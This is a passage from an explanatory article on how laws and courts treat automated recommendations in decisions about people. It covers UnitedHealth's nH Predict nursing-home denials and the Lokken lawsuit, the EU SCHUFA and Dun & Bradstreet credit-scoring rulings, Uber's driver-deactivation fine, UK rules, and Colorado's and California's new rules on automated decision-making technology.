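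The target therefore made the predicted date the default inside the company. In Kentucky, a recommendation could reduce the blame for a release that went wrong, but NaviHealth's target gave case managers a reason not to depart from the prediction even when the patient clearly needed the extra days. The target could also affect a case before the physician saw it, because if the case manager did not ask for more time, nobody inside the company was arguing for the patient.

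Nursing homes also had to justify keeping a patient longer. One training document told case managers that if a nurse argued it was unsafe for a patient to leave, they should point out that the tool had compared the patient with others of similar severity. The document also suggested asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the purpose was to get nursing homes to provide evidence for a longer stay.

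A careful physician could still have corrected a bad recommendation. But in 2021, employees complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for more care, and a supervisor told them that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company did not know of this complaint and that it trained physicians to read every document in a case.

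Those complaints also suggest that physicians did not simply sign whatever reached them, since they were overruling their own staff. The physicians may have believed they were applying Medicare's criteria, but that explanation is weaker for two of the patients, who still needed intravenous antibiotics when the tool predicted they could go home, because Medicare counts such treatment as skilled care. Nobody has published a study comparing the decisions of NaviHealth's physicians with and without a predicted date, so the tool's influence on them remains unmeasured.

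UnitedHealth Group, which bought NaviHealth in 2020, rejects this account. NaviHealth told STAT that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide to the help a patient may need. UnitedHealth said it neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives employees incentives to do so, and that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's coverage criteria.

There are also good reasons to plan for an early discharge. Most people would rather be at home, where the risk of infection is lower, and nursing homes have long profited from keeping patients after they could have left. The Senate subcommittee cites studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less care after leaving the hospital and did at least as well as patients in traditional Medicare. Those results support shorter stays on average, but they cannot show that a particular patient is ready to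 leave on day 17.

### What an appeal requires of the patient

A patient who receives a denial can leave, pay for the care herself, or stay and hope to win an appeal. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The tool predicted a 15-day stay. According to STAT, UnitedHealthcare's denial arrived a couple of days after the predicted date, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, when staff were still using a hoist to move her. Her daughter estimates that she made 100 phone calls. Millam stayed for nearly three months, was billed almost $40,000, and lost her first two appeals before a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full.

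An appeal can go through five levels: the insurer, an outside reviewer under contract to Medicare, a hearing office, an appeals council and a federal court. If the insurer misses its deadline to answer the first appeal, the case automatically goes to the outside reviewer. The later stages can take far longer than the stay. An executive at a hospice and palliative care hospital in New York told STAT that the process could last up to two and a half years for patients with three months to live.

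Patients can also ask an outside contractor for a quick ruling when payment is about to end, but winning may extend payment by only a few days. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that NaviHealth could start another review. She estimated that another denial followed 99.9% of the time. Gloria Bent, a witness at the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-144* (2023), told STAT that she won two appeals for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, but that a new denial came only days later and she lost the third appeal. NaviHealth said that repeated denials can occur because an obstacle to going home has been resolved or the company disagrees with the contractor.

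Across all Medicare Advantage plans, quick appeals against the end of rehabilitation payments rose from roughly 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022, according to STAT. Enrolment also grew, so tools like nH Predict can't explain the whole increase.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

In *prior authorization*, a provider asks the insurer to approve care in advance. RISE's *Medicare Advantage in the hot seat* reports testimony from Jeannie Fuglesten Biniek of the health policy organisation KFF that patients or providers appealed 11% of prior authorization denials in 2021. Of the appealed denials, 82% were overturned fully or partly. These figures cover all kinds of care, so they do not show how often patients appeal and win when an insurer ends a nursing-home stay.

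The 82% reversal rate covers only the denials that were appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong. Out of 100 denials, 11 were appealed and about nine of those were reversed. Nobody reviewed the other 89. If every appeal was decided correctly, the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if all 89 were correct, to about 98%, if all 89 were wrong.

The appealed cases are also not a random sample. People may be more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But the sickest patients may have the strongest cases and be the least able to pursue them. As in Michigan's fraud cases, a reversal does not prove that the original decision was wrong. Millam lost twice before she won, so a lost appeal does not prove that the decision was right either.

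A better method is to review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. The Senate subcommittee cites a 2022 study by the Inspector General of the US health department, which found that 13% of the rejected prior authorization requests in a sample from 2019 met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 82%, but it would amount to about 85,000 wrongly denied requests that year. This figure also doesn't cover stays cut short, so it can't be used as an error rate for nH Predict.

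The reversal rate can fall without decisions improving for most patients. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify denials likely to lead to an appeal. The stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. The subcommittee's staff suspected that the company might concentrate on those cases rather than on wrongful denials in general. If it did, it would lose fewer appeals without helping patients who were unlikely to appeal.

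Ziegler (2026) argues in the law review note *AI-Generated Denials* that AI has made coverage decisions less accurate and more opaque, and that the government must require insurers to share more information. The case for more information is strong whether or not she is right about accuracy, because appeal statistics don't give outsiders a random sample of denials.

### What the Senate subcommittee found about admissions

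The subcommittee obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for prior authorization of post-acute care (care in a facility after a hospital stay) rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. The table gives the rates for admission to skilled nursing facilities, the kind of nursing home Walter was in.

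| Insurer | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's rate was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019. NaviHealth is a plausible cause because 2022 was its first full year of managing this care for the insurer, but the rate had already nearly tripled in 2020, before UnitedHealthcare moved the work to NaviHealth. Humana's rate was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019, although it had contracted with NaviHealth since 2017. CVS had the highest rate throughout.

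These decisions also concern whether to admit a patient, while the staff targets concerned how long patients stayed. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make admission decisions, but one current and one former employee told STAT that NaviHealth had used it to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023.

The subcommittee found more direct evidence of influence in UnitedHealthcare's early 2021 tests of another tool, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. According to the minutes of an internal committee, reviews became faster, and the denial rate rose because of evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. Clinicians still made the denials, so the tool seems to have changed their decisions, but the minutes do not show whether the additional denials were correct.

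According to LeadingAge, an association that represents nursing homes, two members of the Senate subcommittee wrote to the three insurers on 15 July 2026 to ask for information about these denials. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, links the letters to new reports from the Inspector General.

### The federal rule and the Lokken lawsuit

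In April 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued new rules for Medicare Advantage. Since January 2024, insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, and they cannot rely on software that ignores them. CMS told STAT that a tool may help predict the length of a stay, but that insurers cannot end payment based on the prediction alone and a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

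KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* gives an example of details a prediction can miss. A UnitedHealthcare patient named Sullivan had a surgical wound that needed daily dressing changes, and she could not climb stairs. Neither problem appeared in her nH Predict report or her denial notice. Her medical team kept her for another 18 days, and the bill was $10,406.36.

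The rule would clearly prohibit an insurer from stopping payment on the predicted date without reassessing the patient. It is harder to apply when a clinician does reassess her but works for a company that measures stays against the prediction. The Senate subcommittee criticised CMS for not explaining how insurers should keep a predicted length of stay from influencing that assessment, and recommended that insurers' internal committees write rules to prevent it.

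Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare and NaviHealth in federal court in Minnesota on 14 November 2023, alleging that the companies used nH Predict to override doctors and deny coverage. *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (Clough, 2025) reports that on 13 February 2025 the court let their breach of contract claims proceed. According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of their state-law claims. He later confirmed that the remaining contract claims covered only breaches of the plan's own coverage terms.

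The plaintiffs therefore need to show that UnitedHealth broke its promises to members. Showing that it broke Medicare's rules will not be enough. The outcome may depend largely on whether a physician who signs a denial that matches a prediction has made the decision in the sense the plan promised.

Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that on 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal records that may show whether it designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement. The order is not a finding that the allegation is true.

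UnitedHealth then sought to add a *filed-rate* defence, which broadly bars courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a rate set through a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for amendments had passed more than a year earlier. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed the amendment on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). UnitedHealth filed its new answer on 4 September.

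## The European judgment that treated a credit score as a decision

UnitedHealth defends nH Predict by saying that the tool is only a guide and that physicians decide. The German credit agency SCHUFA similarly argued that it supplied information in its scores and its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, held that a credit score can itself be a decision if lenders rely on it heavily enough.

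### Article 22 and its three conditions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court set out three conditions that must all hold before the article applies:

- there is a decision;
- it is "based solely on automated processing", which includes *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person;
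- it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The law's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

The Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains, although it reads like a right that people have to claim. An automated decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

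People subject to these decisions also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA claimed that it only supplied advice to the real decision-maker. An organisation in that position would seem to have none of these duties.

### The refused loan

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA outlined its scoring method and told her the score, which Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) gives as 85.96%. It refused to disclose the factors behind the score or their weights, citing trade secrecy.

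A SCHUFA score is an estimate of the probability that a person will do something, such as repay a loan. The agency assigns the person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as they did.

Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

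SCHUFA runs a recommending system under the do-nothing test. If a bank adds a rule that automatically refuses every applicant who scores below a threshold, the score and the rule together form an acting system, but SCHUFA supplies only the score.

### Why the Court looked at the score and not the refusal

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The automation condition was easily met because software had calculated the score. On the score's effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse loan applicants with an insufficient score in almost all cases. The score therefore played a "determining role", and producing it was itself a decision under Article 22.

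The Court applied the automation condition to SCHUFA's score rather than to the bank's refusal. The score therefore stays under Article 22 even if a loan officer reads and signs every refusal. Her review could change that only if it made the bank rely less on the score.

The Court also argued that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scores. The bank might owe the applicant an explanation but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Companies could then get around Article 22 by dividing the process between them.

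This argument is persuasive about explanations, since only the agency can give one. But a legislature could close the gap without calling the score a decision. Genicot points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit agencies to disclose scores and the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how lenders use the scores. The CJEU had to apply a law that ties the explanation to an automated decision.

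Agencies can still produce credit scores under the ruling if they can rely on one of the exceptions. Germany has a law on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was enough, since it regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provides an exemption. The judgment does not settle whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful.

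### Proving that a lender relied on the score

The CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's account of how strongly the bank relied on the score and did not set a percentage threshold for later cases. It also used "draws strongly" and "determining role" for the same situation, although a bank may draw strongly on both a score and an applicant's income, in which case neither determines the result alone.

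A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores is weak evidence that a bank relies on the score, for the same reason that the rate at which people agree with a recommendation does not measure its influence on them. If a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores but its staff would have refused 95 of them anyway because of their income and debts, the score may have changed only two outcomes.

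Better evidence would come from comparing applicants just above and just below a bank's threshold, as Albright did with defendants in Kentucky. If refusals rise sharply at the threshold while incomes and debts do not change, the score is probably responsible. A regulator could obtain the records needed for this comparison, but an applicant sees only her own refusal.

Genicot also points out that the agency may not know how others will use a score. One bank may refuse everyone below a threshold and another may treat the same score as one factor among several, so the score would be a decision for the first bank but not the second. Landlords, employers and insurers also use credit scores. Yet the agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it can't be sure how its customers will use the score.

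One solution he suggests is to treat all credit agency scores as decisions. Agencies would then know their duties in advance, but they would have those duties even for scores that hardly affect anyone. An agency could also require its customers to report how they use scores. Its duties would then still depend on how much customers actually rely on the scores, but the agency would need honest reports to know this.

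The ruling also divides responsibility awkwardly between SCHUFA and the bank. SCHUFA can correct its data and recalculate a score, but it cannot grant a loan. If OQ asks for human intervention at SCHUFA and an employee raises her score, the bank can still refuse her. A bank that refuses applicants automatically may owe them safeguards of its own. But if a loan officer genuinely considers each case, the bank's refusal may fall outside Article 22. The applicant could then use that article to contest the score but not the refusal.

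### What the agency has to explain

A later Austrian case concerned how much a credit agency must reveal once Article 22 applies. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too low in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough for CK to understand her score. The agency gave her no further information, and the Vienna city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged the council in another court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK should get the data behind her score, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.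 To let her check all this, the agency would also have to list scores from the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It can't avoid this by saying that the calculation is too complicated. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

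Suppose a phone company requires a score of 60 and an applicant has 55. The agency might tell her that she would have scored 63 if she had lived at her current address for three years instead of six months. If she has in fact lived there for four years, she now knows which record to challenge, which she might not have learned from the full formula.

The explanation must also match the score the company used. The Vienna court believed the information CK received implied she was creditworthy, although the agency's actual assessment had led to the refusal. The CJEU held that, if so, her right to an explanation covers the difference between the two results.

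Agencies can still invoke trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did, but they cannot decide for themselves what to withhold. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, an agency must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law cannot rule out access in every case where it would reveal a trade secret.

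This kind of explanation covers the score but not how much weight the phone company gave it. CK could learn why her score was low, but only the phone company could tell her whether a better score would have got her the contract.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wants to clarify that an automated decision that meets the article's conditions is allowed even if a person could have made it.

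Changes of this kind mainly affect when automated decisions are lawful, so the SCHUFA ruling on what counts as a decision could still stand. But the Court supported that ruling partly on the ground that Article 22 is a prohibition. If lawmakers softened the prohibition, credit agencies could argue for a narrower reading of "decision".

The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of the member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU. In February 2026, the governments discussed a revised draft, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), that draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22.

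The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will start once the Parliament has agreed its own position. Article 22 therefore still applies as written, but the talks could change it.

### Automatic account deactivations at Uber

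When a system acts by itself, a regulator does not have to estimate how much anyone relied on it. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The French authority, CNIL, which worked with the Dutch on the case, confirmed the fine in *Automated decisions* (2026). The investigation resulted from a 2020 complaint by a French human rights association on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

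Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated those of drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened in these decisions. A driver with a blocked account cannot take rides or earn money on the platform, so the effect was clearly significant. The software is an acting system by the do-nothing test, because the driver's income stops even if no Uber employee looks at the case.

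Uber disputes some of these findings and plans to appeal. According to *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that a person reviewed any permanent deactivation. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It also considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

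The figure of 126 leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud and covers only one year, whereas the case concerns events from 2018 to 2022. It therefore doesn't show how many drivers the automated decisions affected. The factual dispute over permanent deactivations matters more, because Article 22 would not apply to them if Uber's staff had really made those decisions.

A nominal review would probably not have helped Uber. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that, in an earlier case brought by drivers, the court rejected Uber's argument that people were involved in its decisions and found that their reviews were only symbolic. A National Law Review article about the August 2026 fine likewise warns businesses that routinely approving a system's recommendation is unlikely to count as meaningful human intervention.

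The Court treats a SCHUFA score as a decision in its own right, so the score may fall under Article 22 even if a bank's staff genuinely review it. A deactivation by Uber, in contrast, could fall outside Article 22 if Uber's own staff genuinely reviewed it.

### The UK's different boundary

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, explains that the new rules allow automated decisions in more circumstances, except where the decisions involve sensitive data.

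Article 22C requires safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it, have a person intervene if they ask, and let them dispute the outcome. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved, even when AI materially influences the outcome.

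Suppose a loan officer spends twenty minutes on each application, reads the bank statements, and refuses almost everyone with a low score. In the EU, the agency makes a decision when it produces the score, if the bank relies on the score strongly enough. In the UK, Article 22C would not protect the applicant against the officer's refusal, because her involvement is meaningful. A UK court could still treat the score as a separate decision, but CJEU rulings made since Brexit do not bind it.

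The ICO consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions until 29 May 2026. According to Dechert, the ICO's draft guidance would require businesses to assess thoroughly how much humans are involved, and to be cautious about letting tools make final decisions instead of only analysing data. General information, or a reference to another company's privacy policy, is unlikely to inform job applicants adequately about automated decisions.

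Under the ICO's approach to recruitment, a manager's quick glance at a low-rated candidate does not count as meaningful involvement. This approach could catch many careless reviews. But a reviewer can examine a file carefully and still be strongly influenced by the score on its first page. The UK test depends on the quality of the review, so it gives less protection against this kind of influence.

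### The duty to inquire into the system

UK public authorities have a further duty that applies even when an official makes the decision. It comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, a 1970s case about grammar schools. As Huq recounts, Tameside's council had agreed to replace its selective schools with comprehensives, but a newly elected council decided to keep them. It then had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State considered the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original scheme.

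Lord Diplock examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them. He had therefore not informed himself adequately.

Huq argues that an authority using AI should have to inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of each case. The more an authority relies on the system, the more it should investigate. Suppose a UK council used a risk tool with the same fault as Allegheny County's, which sometimes treated a long family history as no history. A careful official might correct the scores of individual families, but the council would have to test the tool to learn that its data queries were failing.

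This duty does not limit how much an official can rely on a recommendation, so they could still defer to a well-tested system, as the uninformed principal defers to the agent in Aghion and Tirole's model. On Huq's argument, the authority would have to make reasonable inquiries into the system before relying on it heavily.

In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court explained that an authority itself primarily decides what inquiries to make. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed. Showing that further checks would have been sensible isn't enough. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

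The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. He suggests courts should look more closely when AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because when an authority relies substantially on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision. The disagreement would matter most for an authority that had done some testing but not enough. A court applying the existing standard might accept a supplier's accuracy report that would be inadequate under a stricter one.

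People would also need to know that an authority had used AI to challenge its inquiries, but Article 22C does not entitle them to that information when an official was meaningfully involved. The *Tameside* duty applies to public authorities, so it would not help someone like OQ challenge a private bank's refusal.

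## How statutes decide whether a recommendation counts

Under the GDPR, the CJEU had to work out when a credit score counts as a decision. The Colorado General Assembly instead wrote a test of influence into *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to software that "materially influences" certain decisions about people. The governor signed the bill on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. California, the EU and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use other tests, so one law may regulate a tool that another does not.

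### What "materially influence" means in Colorado

The act covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It defines *automated decision-making technology*, or ADMT, as technology that processes personal data and generates an output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Recommending systems therefore qualify as well as acting ones. But the act regulates a tool only if it materially influences the decision, which requires two things:

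- the output is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, so it carries more than negligible weight;
- the output affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision.

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

The requirement about the outcome is the harder one to interpret. Affecting an outcome normally means making it different from what it would have been, which is how researchers think of influence. But the last of the act's examples is altering *how* someone decides, which describes a process. Suppose a loan officer sees a low score, spends five minutes on the file instead of twenty, and refuses an applicant she would have refused anyway. The score changed only how she decided, and the act's wording gives some support both for and against treating that as affecting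 the outcome. The act lets the attorney general settle such questions with rules, including presumptions and examples.

The listed verbs cover some ways a recommendation can influence a decision better than others. "Constraining" and "ranking" describe what happens to a recruiter's options when software draws up her shortlist. None of the verbs describes a default, or a rule that staff must get a supervisor's approval before they depart from a recommendation, so those would have to count as "otherwise meaningfully altering" the process.

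A business that uses a covered tool must tell people beforehand, which it can do with a prominent public notice. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and businesses usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

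The act would not cover several of the systems described so far. It largely exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, including health insurers. The state's Department of Law, headed by the attorney general, believes the act does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). On that reading, the act would not cover a Colorado version of Michigan's fraud software or Allegheny's hotline tool.

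### The exclusion for tools that organise information

The act excludes a tool that people use "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. It separately excludes actions in which software summarises or organises information, but only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision.

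The word "solely" matters because some of these tasks easily turn into recommendations. Software that organises loan files by date leaves the officer to judge them, but if it organises them by the chance of repayment, it has ranked the applicants. A program that turns an officer's notes into a refusal letter is drafting, while one that reads the file and drafts a refusal before she has decided is in effect recommending refusal.

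Even a plain summary can change a decision. If the summary of a loan applicant's file mentions only one of his two jobs, the officer may think his income is too low and refuse the loan. The exclusion probably still applies, even though the summary determined the result, because there was no score or ranking. The legislature based the exclusion on the type of output, which a business can check in advance, and accepted that this would exclude some influential tools.

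### Review by someone who does not default to the output

The act defines *meaningful human review* as review by someone who has the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and who

- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- has training in how to conduct the review;
- "does not default to the system output";
- has enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, kinds of input and main factors.

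This definition describes what people can request after an adverse outcome, which a business has to provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It does not affect whether the act applies. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that there is no general exception for decisions a human has reviewed. In the UK, by contrast, meaningful involvement by an official can remove the safeguards for automated decisions altogether.

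The condition that a reviewer not default to the output is hard to verify. A reviewer who upholds 95 of 100 refusals may have checked each one and found the tool mostly right, or may have skimmed them all. Participants at the public hearing on Colorado's draft rules disagreed over whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Judging by changed outcomes, like counting overrides, rewards a reviewer who reverses good decisions. Allegheny's scoring fault suggests a better check. A business could see whether reviewers upheld refusals less often when the tool had used wrong data.

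According to Mondaq, the department's October draft rules also required the business to shield a reviewer from steering and retaliation, and barred ADMT from performing the review. If the act applied to health insurers, NaviHealth's targets for keeping stays close to the predicted length would be hard to reconcile with such a rule.

### How the repealed 2024 act differed

Colorado passed an earlier law in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have applied to AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains. The act defined a substantial factor as something an AI system generates that assists in the decision and can alter its outcome.

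"Capable of altering" is easier to satisfy than it sounds. If a loan officer consults a score before she decides, the score could have changed her mind, whether or not it did. The new act requires the output to affect the outcome, which is narrower on paper because it excludes a score that merely confirmed what the officer had already concluded. An actual effect is also much harder to prove, because nobody can observe what she would have decided without the score.

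The legislature changed the law's purpose at the same time. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page describes the 2024 act as protection against algorithmic discrimination. The law that replaced it focuses on notices, correction and review, and leaves discrimination mainly to existing law.

### The attorney general's presumption

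In August 2026 the department proposed two versions of the test, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), and asked the public which to adopt. Both start from the same presumption. An output such as a score, ranking or recommendation presumably influenced a decision if

- it concerns the person the decision is about;
- the decision-maker reviewed it, or the business used it to screen what the decision-maker saw;
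- the decision is consistent with it.

The business can then offer contrary evidence. The versions differ in how little weight an output must have had and in what evidence counts.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An output has negligible weight if | its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental | it was not a substantial factor |
| If other factors mattered more | the output can still count | the output may not count, if they mattered significantly more |
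| Evidence that helps the business | The decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output, never saw it, departed from it, or applied another documented and decisive rule | The decision-maker independently reviewed other substantial information that supported the result, with the authority and knowledge to decide on it |

A loan officer might see a score of 40 out of 100 on the first page, spend twenty minutes on the bank statements, and refuse the loan. The lender would struggle to satisfy Standard 1, because the officer saw the score before forming a view and her decision matched it. It would have a good case under Standard 2, because she examined other evidence, understood it and could have approved the loan. Labor and Employment Law Insights likewise concluded that businesses would find Standard 2 easier to satisfy.

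Standard 2 depends mainly on whether the officer was able to decide independently. Evidence from Kentucky casts doubt on whether this is enough. Bail judges there had full authority to demand money and heard about every case, but the recommendation still made them more lenient.

Standard 1 mentions one kind of evidence that bears directly on influence, a judgement the officer records before she sees the output. If she records 300 provisional decisions and changes 24 of them after seeing the scores, the lender knows the scores changed 8% of her decisions. But she has to study every file without help, which removes much of the time saving. She may also write down a hasty first view if she knows a score is coming.

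The department published a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) welcomes the department's choice of Standard 2, though the draft was more mixed than that suggests. According to Mondaq, relevant evidence still included whether the decision-maker had consulted the output and whether the decision departed from it. The draft also added whether internal documents told staff to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the tool processed data that the decision-maker could not reasonably review herself. The second addition would count against a lender whose score drew on thousands of records the officer never saw, however long she spent on the bank statements.

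Crenshaw objects to the presumption itself because it "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer and an accurate tool reach the same conclusion independently, so a business is more likely to trigger it when its tool is accurate.

A decision that agrees with the tool's output was not necessarily influenced by it, so the presumption will cover many refusals that the tool did not change. It can also miss real influence. If a distrustful officer refuses someone because the tool recommended them highly, her decision is inconsistent with the output and the presumption does not arise.

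But a presumption only settles who has to produce evidence. The lender knows how its staff used the score, what they read and how long they took, while the applicant sees only her own refusal. She could almost never prove that the score changed the decision, so placing the burden on the lender is reasonable even if most of the refusals would have happened without the score.

The draft's employment examples show how much the burden could matter. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes one in which a promotion tool scores candidates and the presumption applies even if the manager also interviews all of them and reads their files. Crenshaw wants the department to revise examples that he considers inconsistent with the evidence it would accept in rebuttal. But an example like this one need not conflict with the rest of the rule, because the manager's interviews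 could still help the employer rebut the presumption.

The department was free to revise the October wording after the hearing, and it adopted its rules on 19 November. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that a company that declines a human review as commercially unreasonable must support this with specific evidence. A lawsuit challenging the act, brought by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, may delay enforcement. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the court to block the act. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

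### California asks whether the software replaced a person

California's regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business does this when it uses the output to make a significant decision without *human involvement*. Human involvement requires a person who

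- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

California's regulations don't cover a business's software if a reviewer meets all of these conditions. In Colorado, human review is mainly a remedy for someone who has already had a bad result.

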